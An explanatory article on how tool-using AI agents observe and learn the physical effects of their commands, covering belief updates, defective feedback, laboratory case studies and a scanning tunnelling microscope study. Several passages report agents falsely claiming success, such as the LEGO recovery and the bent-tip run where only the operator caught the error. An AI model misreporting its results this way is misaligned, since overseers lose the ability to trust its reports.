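# How tool-using AI agents learn the physical consequences of their actions

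## What does a tool-using agent see of its own effects?

An AI agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Companies and laboratories now use agents to run scientific instruments, household devices, shops and servers. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing structured commands, known as *tool calls*, which outside software or equipment carries out. The agent then receives a result, such as a temperature, a status code, a line of a log, a photograph or a message. It has no other access to what it did. If it sets an unplugged heater to 60 degrees, it finds out that the heater isn't working only if some returned value differs from what a working heater would have produced.

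*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a *harness*, the software around the model. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, picks the tool call out of the model's reply, executes it, and appends the result to the text for the next turn, when the model chooses again. The model retains nothing between turns, so it has only what the harness passes back in from earlier steps.

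In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with cameras, robotic arms, laboratory instruments and smart-home equipment, much of it simulated. They point out that tool access lets an agent operate a device but doesn't ensure that the agent can get informative observations or verify what it did. In one simulated LEGO assembly, a two-brick structure drifted about 21 mm, but the agent, running GPT-6, took this for minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. In another, an agent running Claude Opus 5 declared its recovery successful and planned the next brick for the old location, although the supporting bricks had moved by roughly 66 to 73 mm. These examples can't be read as failure rates, because the outcome categories add up to six cases out of ten for one model and eleven out of ten for the other.

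### The formal picture

Decision theory has a standard description of an actor in this position, the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the classic account of it for artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

- The **state**, *s*, is how the world is, whether or not anything reports it.
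- The **action**, *a*, is what the agent does, here a tool call.
- The **transition** probability, P(s′|s,a), is the chance that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.
- The **observation**, *o*, is what the agent receives afterwards. O(o|s′,a) is the chance of receiving *o* when action *a* has left the world in state s′.
- The **belief**, b(s), is the probability that the agent should give to each state, in view of everything it has done and received so far.

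*NeSyFS* (2026), a framework for language-model agents, applies this description directly. The observations are the environment's textual responses, and during a run the agent observes neither the state nor the reward function.

The belief changes in two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write out. The agent first predicts what its action did, and then corrects the prediction in the light of the observation:

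b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′|s,a) · b(s)

b_new(s′) = O(o|s′,a) · b̄(s′) ÷ Σₓ O(o|x,a) · b̄(x)

The sum in the second line runs over all possible states x and makes the probabilities add up to one. Leaving out the prediction makes the belief wrong whenever actions change the state. Chattopadhayay and Halder made this mistake in an earlier version of their algorithm.

An observation corrects an agent's belief only to the extent that its probability differs between the possible states. In an invented example, an agent tells a pump to run. Such a command produces proper flow nine times in ten, and a blocked line prevents it one time in ten, so the prediction step gives flow a probability of 0.9. The pump's electronics then return "OK", as they do for 99 valid commands in 100, whether or not the line is blocked. The factor 0.99 therefore cancels, and the belief stays at 0.9. Next the agent reads a flow meter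 that is right 95 percent of the time. The belief rises to about 0.994 if the meter shows flow and falls to about 0.32 if it shows none.

Language models do not do this calculation unless someone builds it in. A typical agent chooses its actions based on a transcript, so two transcripts that justify the same belief can lead to different actions if their wording or order differs. Chattopadhayay and Halder moved the calculation into a separate module and showed the model only the resulting probabilities. Returns, calibration and consistency improved on two test problems, a classic puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors and a simulated network attack. Both problems came with P and O fully specified, but laboratory equipment such as a pump does not come with a table of O.

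According to *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), no amount of reasoning guarantees the right next action when two states yield the same observation but require different actions. Suppose a request reaches a server and takes effect, but the reply is lost. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If the command was "dispense 5 ml", repeating it may double the dose, and not repeating it may leave the flask empty. The agent can resend a command like "set the rate to 40", because a second copy leaves the pump at the same rate. Wang tested the effect of the interface by holding the model, the task and the injected fault fixed. Across three model families, the rate of false claims about the final outcome was 27.8 percentage points lower when the interface supplied evidence of that outcome, although the benefit varied a good deal from model to model.

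### From the pump to the prompt

When an agent calls a tool to set a pump to 40 ml a minute, the command passes from the model through the harness, the tool's code and the device's driver to the pump's motor. Information about the effect comes back through the same links, and each one can drop or change some of it.

Suppose a pump is set to 40 ml a minute, but worn tubing lets it move only 34. Many pumps have no flow meter, so their electronics calculate the flow by counting the motor's turns and multiplying by a calibration figure. The motor is turning at the right speed, so the sensor reading is 40. A flow meter further down the line would read 34, though it would miss a leak beyond it.

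The **driver** is the software that translates between a computer and a device. In the Model Hardware Standard, a specification from Anthropic, the driver offers simple commands such as "read" and "write". A write can return as soon as the device accepts the value. A read is better evidence if the device returns a measurement, but some devices answer a query for the flow rate with the target they hold in memory. The agent gets "40" in either case and can't tell from the number whether it was measured. Drivers also round values, convert units and sometimes return a reading stored a few seconds earlier.

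The **wrapper** is the code that presents the driver to the model as a tool. Many wrappers follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Its *Tools* (2026) specifies that a result may contain text, images, audio or structured data, with a flag named isError. The wrapper's author can declare a schema requiring, for instance, that "flow" be a number, but a measured 34, a target of 40 and a value left over from yesterday would all satisfy it. The flag marks only failures that the wrapper's code detects. If the code passes the command on and receives no error, it will return a normal result even if the tubing has come off.

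Errors can also fail to reach the model because the harness does not pass them on. Under the standard, harnesses should pass on a tool's own errors, but they need not pass on protocol errors, such as a malformed request or a server fault, which occur in the exchange of messages. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for the standard's programming library, goes further and describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". It also tells programmers to put any hint about recovery in the text of the result, because the model has nothing else to work with.

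The next stage is the **log**, the harness's record of calls and results. On a long task, the log outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the harness cuts or compresses it. A summary such as "pump running at 40 ml/min" no longer shows whether the figure came from a meter or from the command. *CarryOn* (2026) trains a selector to decide what an agent keeps, and its labelling instructions guard against this problem. They treat a successful response as evidence that the call returned, and distinguish between the intended targets of a change, the targets processed, and the effects that a later query confirmed.

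The remaining information enters the model's **context**, the text and images it uses to choose what to do next, but the model can still miss details there. Dai and colleagues found that models overlooked millimetre-scale gaps between LEGO bricks even with views from several cameras.

### Five defects of feedback

*Consequence feedback* is the part of an agent's observations that shows what its action changed. Losses along the chain make this feedback defective in five ways.

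| Defect | What reaches the agent | With the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing about the effect | The call times out, or the pump has no sensor |
| Partial | Some of the changes and not others | The flow rate, but not the puddle under the bench |
| Delayed | A true report of an earlier moment | A reading from before the flow settled |
| Summarised | A digest without the detail that mattered | "Run complete", for an hour with a four-minute stall |
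| False | A report that contradicts the state | "40 ml/min" from a blocked line |

False feedback is harder for an agent to detect than missing or outdated feedback. When nothing comes back, or the timestamp is old, the agent has reason to be unsure, but a false report looks like an accurate one. Whether it misleads the agent depends on whether the agent has the right observation model, O, for its instruments. For example, a meter that always reads ten percent high does no harm to an agent that allows for it.

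Ordinary software has these defects too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates an *effect channel*, through which an action changes the world, from a *response channel*, through which the agent learns of the result. Most agent frameworks are built on the assumption that the two agree. The paper lists four ways they can disagree: a timeout after the action has been sent, a change that is not yet visible when the agent checks, an operation that only partly succeeds, and a conflict with a change someone else has made since the agent last checked. Partial success is easy to misclassify, because if a server applies half of a change and returns its usual success code, the effect is partial but the feedback is false. A *silent failure* occurs when an action fails and nothing returned to the agent indicates it.

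### Acknowledgement and readback

An *acknowledgement* is a signal that the command was sent or received. A *readback* is a measurement taken after the command to see its effect. In the pump example, the "OK" was an acknowledgement and did not change the agent's belief at all, while the flow meter gave a readback.

People mistook sending a command for the command being carried out long before there were AI agents. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened as pressure rose, as it should have, but failed to close when pressure fell. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators relied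 on the light and believed the valve was shut. Worried that the system was filling up with water, they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core was severely damaged. If they had left the flow alone, the core would have survived the stuck valve.

The plant added the light after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, so someone had seen that operators needed information about the valve. But the light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

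Other evidence was available that morning, but it was hard to use. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, some instruments went off their scales, and the printer that recorded the alarms ran over two hours behind. An operator who ignored the light when judging the valve's position would still have had to rely on this evidence. But the light looked the same whether the valve was closed or stuck open, and the operators gave it more weight than readings that could distinguish the two.

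Acknowledgements are still useful, though how much an agent can infer from them depends on the device. A missing one suggests that the command never arrived. If a pump refuses commands when it jams, an "OK" from it is some evidence that the motor isn't jammed.

### What sets physical effects apart

An agent that edits a file can observe the effect directly by reading the file back. It can also save a copy before the edit and restore it later. Direct observation and reversal are not always possible in software (an agent can't take back a sent email, for example), and they are rarely possible for physical effects.

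A tool-using agent has no general way to undo its actions. Wang divides operations that change something into reversible ones, ones that a further action can compensate for, and irreversible ones. A single pump command can fall into more than one category, because the agent can reset the rate but cannot take the reagent back out of the wrong flask. Time also limits what an agent can observe. Dai and colleagues note that a moment in the physical world does not return, and that a model cannot directly observe a change that has already happened.

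Some effects are also delayed. A room takes time to warm, so a temperature reading taken too early won't show the heater's effect. Of the simulated-home tasks of Dai and colleagues, 15 had timing requirements. Claude Opus 5 met all of those requirements on 10 tasks, and two OpenAI models did so on 8 each. Often the agent had submitted a schedule, but the device was in the wrong state at the next checkpoint.

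Equipment also wears, so the same command has a different effect in the sixth month than in the first. The transition probabilities drift, and experience that was accurate when the agent gathered it becomes outdated.

Finally, some effects are outside the range of every sensor, such as vapour in the room, vibration that disturbs a neighbouring balance, or a slow leak behind the bench. O is the same whether or not these effects occurred. Repeated readings average out noise, but they give the agent no information about the leak, so its belief about the leak remains what it was after the prediction step.

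### Three meanings of "learn"

A language-model agent can learn from the effects of its actions by having its weights updated, by revising its beliefs during a task, or by keeping notes. How long the learning lasts depends on the method.

A model's **weights** are the numbers that are set during training. Developers can run an agent on many tasks, score the results and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The change carries over to every later task. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that such training is usually too slow to do while an agent is working, so the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

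Within one task, the agent can revise its belief as results accumulate in its context. For example, it sets a pump to 40, reads 34 on a flow meter, and raises the setting to 47. This requires no further training, but the revised belief is lost when the transcript is gone.

The harness can store **notes or skills**, meaning text or working code, and supply them in later tasks. In some designs, the model reads and writes this memory through tool calls. Our agent might record that pump 2 delivers 15 percent less than its setting, which is correct and saves the next run a calibration. Suppose a technician then replaces the tubing and no tool reports the change. The next agent reads the note and sets the pump to 47 to deliver 40, but the pump now delivers 47.

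## How can an agent learn what its commands do to physical equipment?

Before an agent sends a command, it needs some idea of what the command will do to the device (P, in the notation above) and how the instruments will respond (O). It has to work out both from text the model read in training, the device's documentation, its own guesses about outcomes, trials on the equipment, corrections from people, and sometimes extra training on tool use. These sources differ most in whether they provide evidence about the particular device the agent is controlling.

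### What the model has already read

Training text includes many manuals, forum threads and pieces of driver code, and a model can often get an unfamiliar device working with little else. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 five tasks with a robot dog, including connecting to its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The model took about 12 minutes, averaged over three trials. A team of people using Claude had taken 264 minutes, and a team without it never finished all five tasks. Much of the model's code worked on the first try, before the dog had returned any feedback. In *I Gave Claude a Laser*, a physicist connected Claude to a laser diode, a power supply and an optical power meter, and found its understanding of the physics surprisingly good.

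Training teaches a model about kinds of device, not about the particular equipment it controls. A model may have learned that pumps lose flow as their tubing wears, and so give some probability to a shortfall, but have no information that the tubing on pump 2 is worn. Training also covers software faults better than equipment faults, because programmers write down most of what goes wrong with code, while technicians leave much of what they know about foam or sticking valves unwritten. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that its physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

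### Documentation written for an agent

The Model Hardware Standard is an attempt to put some of that unwritten knowledge where an agent can read it. Anthropic developed the standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026.

Each device's driver makes the device discoverable on the network in a standard format and contains tags, in which the user describes the machine in ordinary language. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robot arm, which an agent may not be able to work out from the code. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their setup. From the tags, the driver generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads this file,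 then controls the device through the Model Context Protocol, a command line or programs that chain driver commands.

The most useful tag for the pump in the earlier examples would be a note that the "flow" figure comes from counting the motor's turns. An agent that read it would know that the figure can also be 40 when the line is blocked, and could look for a second instrument. The tag would in effect give the agent part of O. But the tag exists only if the person describing the pump knows where the figure comes from and thinks it worth mentioning, and it isn't updated automatically if the pump changes.

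Safety limits are more dependable than the rest of the file because they hold even when the agent misunderstands them. *Holding the Light* (2026), the quantum computing company QuEra's account of its work with the standard, describes bounds, interlocks and emergency stops that operate at the hardware interface, independently of the model. The blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports a remark by Virginie Ruetten, a neuroscientist at Janelia, that such limits keep an agent from bleaching a sample with too much laser power. The essay adds that they protect equipment better than they protect experiments. An agent can stay within the permitted range and still use up a unique sample. Even a "read" may do harm, since some measurements consume material or expose the specimen.

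Some equipment can't be used with the standard yet. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic told Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, that not every existing device has a programming interface and that the company is working with manufacturers to add one. Outsiders also had little to check at first, because Anthropic had published neither the text of the standard nor a test suite for drivers when the IT company noze looked on 29 August (*Model Hardware Standard*).

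### Imagined outcomes

Some agents also try to think ahead by writing out what they expect to observe after each action they are considering, then scoring the actions based on these predictions. Developers have credited the gains from this method to the model's knowledge of its environment. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested that explanation in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where an agent has to find objects, heat, cool or clean them, and put them somewhere.

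Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decision points and offered the model four actions at each. One of the four was currently impossible, such as taking a mug from a table the agent had already left. A planning program calculated the shortest route to the goal from each resulting state, so the researchers knew which choice was best. The model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the one with the highest rating. The researchers kept this setup fixed and varied only a short note attached to each action. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the agent chose correctly. Random choice would score about 26%.

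| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| True result, newly revealed objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| True result in full | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| True result with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

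The models used the notes, since true results helped and swapped ones hurt, but their own predictions helped no more than filler. They mainly struggled to predict whether an action would work at all. Llama-8B described 86 percent of failed actions as successful. In one case, the agent was already standing at a bin containing the CD it needed, but the model predicted that the agent would walk to the bin and find the CD there. This prediction raised its rating of the pointless move from 6.82 to 7.47, above the best action's 7.34. With the environment's actual reply, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04. The two larger models correctly predicted failure more often, but mostly for actions they had already ranked last.

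For those two models, hiding the newly revealed objects removed about two thirds of the benefit of a true result. Better prediction could not have provided that part of the benefit, because it came from learning what was in the drawer.

The method looked much better over whole games. Qwen-27B completed 81.3 percent of 134 unseen games without notes, 90.3 percent with its own predictions and 88.8 percent with true observations. Its predictions helped even though two thirds of the target objects it imagined were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each location produced 6.0 of the 9.0 points gained. When the researchers shuffled the predictions among the actions, success dropped by 14.2 points. Chen and Chen conclude that imagining an action's outcome helps by restating what the agent already believes about that action when it chooses.

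Foresight without new evidence can help an agent use what it knows, which is very useful on a long task, but it can't reveal that the agent's beliefs are wrong. It repeats the prediction step of the belief update with the same P, without an observation to correct the result. An agent that doesn't know the tubing is worn will predict 40 ml a minute every time. A prediction from a better-informed source can supply information the agent lacks, and notes written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points. The study covers only one-step foresight in a text game, so applying it to instruments is an extrapolation, though the reason for the result doesn't seem specific to households.

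### Trial with readback

An agent can learn what a command does most directly by sending it and measuring the effect. Anthropic watched Claude do this with a laser. Claude made an adjustment, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated the process. It then wrote what it had learned into a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

QuEra carried out a much larger version. Its quantum computers control atoms with lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. Temperature, vibration and pressure constantly shift that frequency, and layers of automatic feedback correct it. A large disturbance breaks this "lock", and the machine stops until someone restores it. Recovery is difficult because the laser can settle at several stable frequencies, called modes, and it looks locked even in a wrong one. The operator can't detect this error from a stability reading alone and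 also needs to measure the absolute wavelength.

Four specialists had earlier written a recovery script by hand. It went through the steps a person would take at the bench, in the same order every time. According to noze, which summarises case studies that QuEra and other partners wrote for Anthropic, it worked 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. QuEra then gave Claude access to a working laser on a testbed. In noze's description, the work went round a cycle of four roles, with a fresh instance of the model in each:

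1. One instance proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Another wrote the idea into the script.
3. A third ran the script on the live laser and logged every step.
4. A fourth read the log and decided what to change.

The cycle ran unattended overnight for hundreds of passes. In QuEra's own account, a single agent did every step of this loop, proposing a recovery, trying it, reading the result and refining it. Lessons from one pass carried over to the next through the script and the logs, with no change to the model's weights.

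By morning, the script was succeeding 96 percent of the time, in about six seconds. Claude had replaced the fixed sequence with a decision tree. The new script first reads the instruments, then identifies the type of disturbance and adjusts only the controls that could help, which may be just one or two if the frequency has barely moved. It reports success only when one signal confirms a lock and the measured wavelength matches the target.

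QuEra then tested the script with no agent involved. QuEra disturbed the laser in seven different ways, a hundred times each, without giving the script any information about the cause. The script restored the correct lock in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3 percent. The script fixed the easier faults in between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds and needed 10 to 14 for the hardest, whereas an expert takes 5 to 10 minutes. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the rig, and the script did not falsely report success in any of them. The laser also jumped modes by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered every time.

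These are a company's tests of its own work, on one testbed. Apart from the 43 spontaneous jumps, they cover only the kinds of disturbance that the engineers thought to induce. The saving in labour is also hard to estimate, because QuEra (2026), in a press release, reports that the old script took two to three weeks of work, whereas noze reports several months. This discrepancy doesn't affect the 695 recoveries.

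The finished product is an ordinary program that runs without the model, partly because a model that reasons at every step is too slow for some operations. The program is also more predictable. Engineers can read it line by line, and unlike a language model, it always responds to the same readings in the same way, so the 700 trials tested exactly what QuEra plans to install. The program can handle any state that its conditions cover, but it doesn't learn, so if the laser ages and develops a new kind of fault, someone will have to start the cycle again.

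Trial and error suited this problem because a failed attempt took only a few seconds. The same was true when QuEra asked the agent to improve the quality of the lock, which depends on twelve interacting feedback settings. The agent went through roughly 12,500 evaluations, and the system detected and reversed every setting that dropped the lock. A setting can reduce the signal an agent is minimising and still add noise that the signal does not capture, so the team used an instrument the agent could not influence to compare its settings with a specialist's manual tuning. The results were indistinguishable over most of the measured range, but the agent's settings suppressed a resonance near 220 kHz that the manual tuning had left.

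Mistakes are harder to recover from in wet laboratory work. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent rejected a poor dose-response curve because the highest concentrations had saturated the reading. It discarded the plate and repeated the run with half the top concentration, which gave a good fit. The agent learned from the readback that its top concentration was too high, but it used up a plate in the process. With a scarce sample, it might have had only one attempt.

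Readings can also change for reasons unrelated to the command. Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, measured 9,143 dispenses to improve its model of pipetting precision. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. An agent that simply fitted the readings would have attributed that variation to its own pipetting. The company had to redesign the experiment, including by randomising the order of dispensing and prefilling the wells to a constant volume.

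### Correction by people

Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used the Model Hardware Standard to automate the BCA assay, a routine measurement of the total protein in a sample that requires a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work together. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a protein solution, judged by how closely its transfers matched an expert's on the same plate. According to noze, it settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution, both of which Genentech's experts considered reasonable. It also recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a tip or detect fluid. However, an agent sometimes misunderstands what kind of problem it has, and further trials can then make matters worse.

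Foam was harder for Claude to handle. Viscous solutions form bubbles, which distort the volume drawn into the tip, cause false level-sensor readings and spoil the final optical reading. Claude received an error and took it for a software fault. It retried in the same well with different parameters, which agitated the liquid and produced more bubbles. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) also reports that Claude's first response created more foam and that experts had to step in. They told Claude that bubbles were the cause, and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to a set of reusable liquid-handling skills.

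Retrying is often the right response to a temporary software fault but the wrong response to foam, and the agent had not used the error to distinguish between them. Its retries also changed what it was trying to diagnose. It could have tried a clean well without being prompted and learned from the result, but only if it had first taken foam seriously as an explanation. A belief update can only shift probability among the states an agent considers, so a state with zero probability stays at zero regardless of the instrument readings. The researchers added foam to the explanations the agent considered and supplied a remedy.

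QuEra ran into a similar limit. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware because it understood the rig through its programs. QuEra credits its laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, with stopping the agent more than once before it spent effort on plausible but wrong ideas. This kind of help requires someone who knows the equipment and is paying attention, which is hard to combine with unattended work. Some of QuEra's experiments sat paused all night, waiting for an approval. A saved correction can prevent the same mistake in the next run, but it is only as general as its author made it. For example, a rule about bubbles would not have helped Tetsuwan with evaporation.

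### Training on the effects of tools

Training might give a model habits that carry over to many devices, such as checking a device's state before changing it. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried to teach such habits to small open models, which they say delete things without asking, repeat commands and reread information they already have.

The method builds on existing labels in the Model Context Protocol. A tool's provider can mark it as *read-only* (it changes nothing), *destructive* (it may delete or overwrite something), or *idempotent* (repeating an identical call has no further effect). Of the pump commands discussed earlier, "set the rate to 40" is idempotent and "dispense 5 ml" is not.

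The labels are advisory and, unlike the safety limits in a hardware driver, don't block any action, so a tool labeled read-only can still move a motor. Kovalenko and Redchych also found that the labels often don't reach the model. They cite Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that the labels are widely used but too coarse to show what a call does.

For training, the two researchers built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Every tool has a declaration of its effect, of whether it is idempotent and of which records it reads and writes. An effect counts as destructive if nobody can take it back. Sending an email is therefore destructive, even though the mailbox only gains a message, because the recipients will have read it. With these declarations, a program can replay an agent's calls and check them against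 three rules, without a human judge:

- The user confirmed every destructive call beforehand.
- The agent never repeated a change that was not idempotent.
- The agent read the relevant state before changing it.

Training on examples of correct behaviour raised the task success of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, from 53 to 99 percent on tasks like those in training. Success rose from 52 to 81 percent on unfamiliar kinds of task, and from 74 to 83 percent in an online shop whose tools the model had never encountered. Further training on examples of mistakes did not improve the results further.

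The models used new tools efficiently, but their caution transferred less well. A model that had never seen the effect labels learned to ask for confirmation when it saw particular tool names, and it lost much of this habit in the shop. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only slightly. An agent trained in this way on one laboratory's "dispense" command might therefore fail to ask for confirmation before using another laboratory's "transfer" command.

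In the experiment, the program that checked the agent's calls could also rely on a complete list of effects, which nobody can write for physical equipment such as a pump. The list was complete because the simulated office contained only the effects its designers had written into it.

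## What happens when the physical state is hidden from the agent?

A *hidden state* is a fact about the world that affects the outcome of an action but that no available reading shows directly. If a pump only counts motor turns, an agent using it can't tell when a line is blocked, but adding a flow meter would reveal the blockage. Other instruments depend on a state that no sensor can show, and their operators still have to work on it. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, had language-model agents do this kind of work at Boston College, on a microscope whose most important part is too small to see.

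### The tip of the microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope images individual atoms with a sharp metal needle. According to the documentation of Scanbot, a program that automates such microscopes, the needle's tip scans a surface from less than a nanometre away while the instrument monitors a small electric current that "tunnels" across the gap. The current depends on the surface directly below the tip, so a computer can assemble an image from the current at each position.

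The image also depends on how the last few atoms of the tip, its apex, are arranged. If the apex has two points, every feature on the surface appears twice. If a loose cluster of atoms clings to it, the image has streaks. The operator has to infer the shape of the apex from these signs, but they are ambiguous. Streaks can also come from debris on the surface, and features that appear in pairs may really be paired on the surface.

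Operators often have to *condition* the tip, or reshape its apex, before they can measure anything useful. They apply a short voltage pulse between the tip and the sample, or repeatedly push the tip into the surface in a controlled way, which is known as tip shaking. Either action may sharpen the apex, blunt it or leave a cluster of atoms on it, and nobody can predict which. The work can take an expert hours. Cheng and colleagues use the term *action-outcome uncertainty* for cases like this, where an action changes the system unpredictably and only later measurements reveal the change. In the notation above, P(s′|s,a) is spread over good and bad outcomes, and the agent doesn't know *s* either.

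### Linked measurements and an apprenticeship

The researchers connected the models to the microscope through a harness called Quailbot. It gives the agent four commands: read a setting, write a setting, move a setting gradually from one value to another, and trigger a named action. The human operator writes a file that lists what the agent may do and links each capability to the measurements that should follow its use. When the agent sends a command that changes something, the harness goes through these steps:

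1. It checks the command against the file and rejects anything the file doesn't allow.
2. It passes the command to the instrument.
3. It takes the linked measurements, such as a live image of the current scan.
4. It adds the results to the log and returns them to the model before the model chooses again.

If a linked measurement fails, the harness records the failure. The agent therefore gets a readback after every change without asking for one, which removes one common reason for acting blindly. But the readback is an image of the surface made with the tip, so it shows the apex only indirectly.

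A human expert then trained the agent on the microscope. At first the agent had to ask permission before acting, and later it worked more freely. The expert taught it shaking and pulsing, and how to tell dirt on the surface from a fault in the tip. The agent saved what it learned as reusable skills and memory notes, and it had 40 notes by the end. One note recorded a sequence of motor moves that is safe on this sample but dangerous on another.

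Some lessons concerned effects that were not obvious from the readbacks. In its final training run, the agent used the gradual command to reach the shaking amplitude, which made each shake far longer than it had planned. The operator had to correct this, and the run ended with a good tip after two such corrections.

### Two successful runs

In the main tests, the agent received a starting prompt and no further messages until it reported that it had finished. The operator had deliberately spoiled the tip beforehand. The sample was a crystal of iron telluride at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero.

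In the first run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the tip began with a doubled apex and its images showed no atomic lattice. The agent chose a gentler version of the shaking it had learned, with one setting at a tenth of the expert's value. When a half-finished scan showed a protrusion rising towards the tip, the agent withdrew the tip. Later it moved to an area it expected to be clean, found a triangular piece of debris there, and made its next move 50 percent longer. After 70.8 minutes it delivered an image that clearly showed the lattice.

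To measure the improvement, Cheng and colleagues used the fact that a regular lattice produces four sharp peaks in an image's Fourier transform, which breaks the image down into repeating patterns. Their score, BraggZ, compares those peaks with the background:

BraggZ = ¼ · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − B) ÷ D

Here Sᵢ is the strength of peak i, B is the median strength of the background, and D is the background's typical deviation from that median. The first run raised the score from 20.7 to 295.4. The score has no pass mark, so a human expert also inspected the raw images rather than relying on the agent's own report.

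The second run used Claude Opus 5 and a different tungsten tip. By then the motor that moves the tip to new places on the sample had jammed, and the agent was told this in its prompt. It made four moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result after each, whereas the first agent had moved more than a thousand steps at a time. After 116 minutes it delivered a tip that scored 79.5, and the expert accepted it. The Fourier transform also gave evidence that the tip had become sensitive to magnetism, which some experiments require but nobody had asked for here.

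The agent in this run applied two voltage pulses with the same settings, 5 volts for one millisecond, and scanned the same patch of surface before and after each. The first pulse turned the apex into a cluster with several points, and the second sharpened it. The second pulse acted on the apex that the first had left behind, so the different results don't show that pulses themselves are random, though the distinction hardly matters to an operator who can't see the apex. Because the settings were identical, the agent needed the images, not just a log of commands, to tell that the first pulse had done harm and the second had repaired it. A script with a fixed number of pulses might have stopped after the first.

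Cheng and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the same prompt as Opus 5, including the warning about the jam. It began with moves of 200 and 500 steps, went back to moves of 1,000 to 3,000, and never delivered a usable tip. So being warned about a fault did not guarantee that an agent would adapt to it. The two successes show that strong models can do the task, but a few runs on one microscope can't establish how often they would succeed.

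### A bent tip

The researchers also tested the agent in conditions it had never met. Without telling the agent, the operator bent a tungsten tip, as can happen by accident when someone loads one into the microscope. The agent soon reported that it had resolved the lattice. In this run, only the operator, who looked at the image and rejected the claim, prevented a false report of success.

The agent carried on and reached a stable tip on a clean area, but it still saw no lattice. It noticed that the current kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes, a sign that the tip was touching the sample, and that the jumps occurred over smooth ground rather than over the debris. It suggested that a persistent second point on the apex was the cause. It stopped after trying every conditioning procedure it had, without considering that the whole tip might be bent.

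The operator then took over and failed too. The best human result scored 46.0, with lattice peaks in only one direction, compared with 19.0 to 25.7 for the runs in which agents delivered nothing. The operator knew that the tip was bent and still could not get a full lattice from it in a reasonable time, so the agent's failure to repair the tip is no evidence of poor skill. A correct diagnosis would still have helped, because an agent that suspected a bent tip could have asked sooner for a replacement, which is the sensible fix.

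It is harder to say whether the agent should have made that diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues point out that the case doesn't prove the available observations were enough to distinguish a bent tip from other causes. The human attempt doesn't settle this either, because the person attempting the repair already knew the cause. A fair comparison would give the same images and current readings to an expert who didn't know the cause.

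### A holder that software could not turn

Another run, with a fresh, straight tip, failed after 222 minutes. The agent judged that the tip had improved, but every area it could reach was full of impurities. It stopped and proposed replacing or mechanically reshaping the tip.

The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a new part of the crystal. This can only be done by hand, and the file of permitted actions didn't mention it, nor did the agent's training or notes. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild shake and no pulses, which suggests that the tip had already been nearly good enough and the obstacle was the dirty surface. The agent was right to stop and ask for physical help, but it asked for the wrong kind. An image depends on both the tip and the surface, and the agent couldn't reach a clean surface to test the tip separately.

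### Steps commanded and distance moved

When the motor first jammed, the operator did not tell the agent. The agent noticed that something was wrong and guessed that the motor had carried the tip off the crystal and onto the epoxy glue that holds the crystal in place, so it commanded longer moves. As with the foam at Genentech, the agent acted on an explanation that turned out to be wrong.

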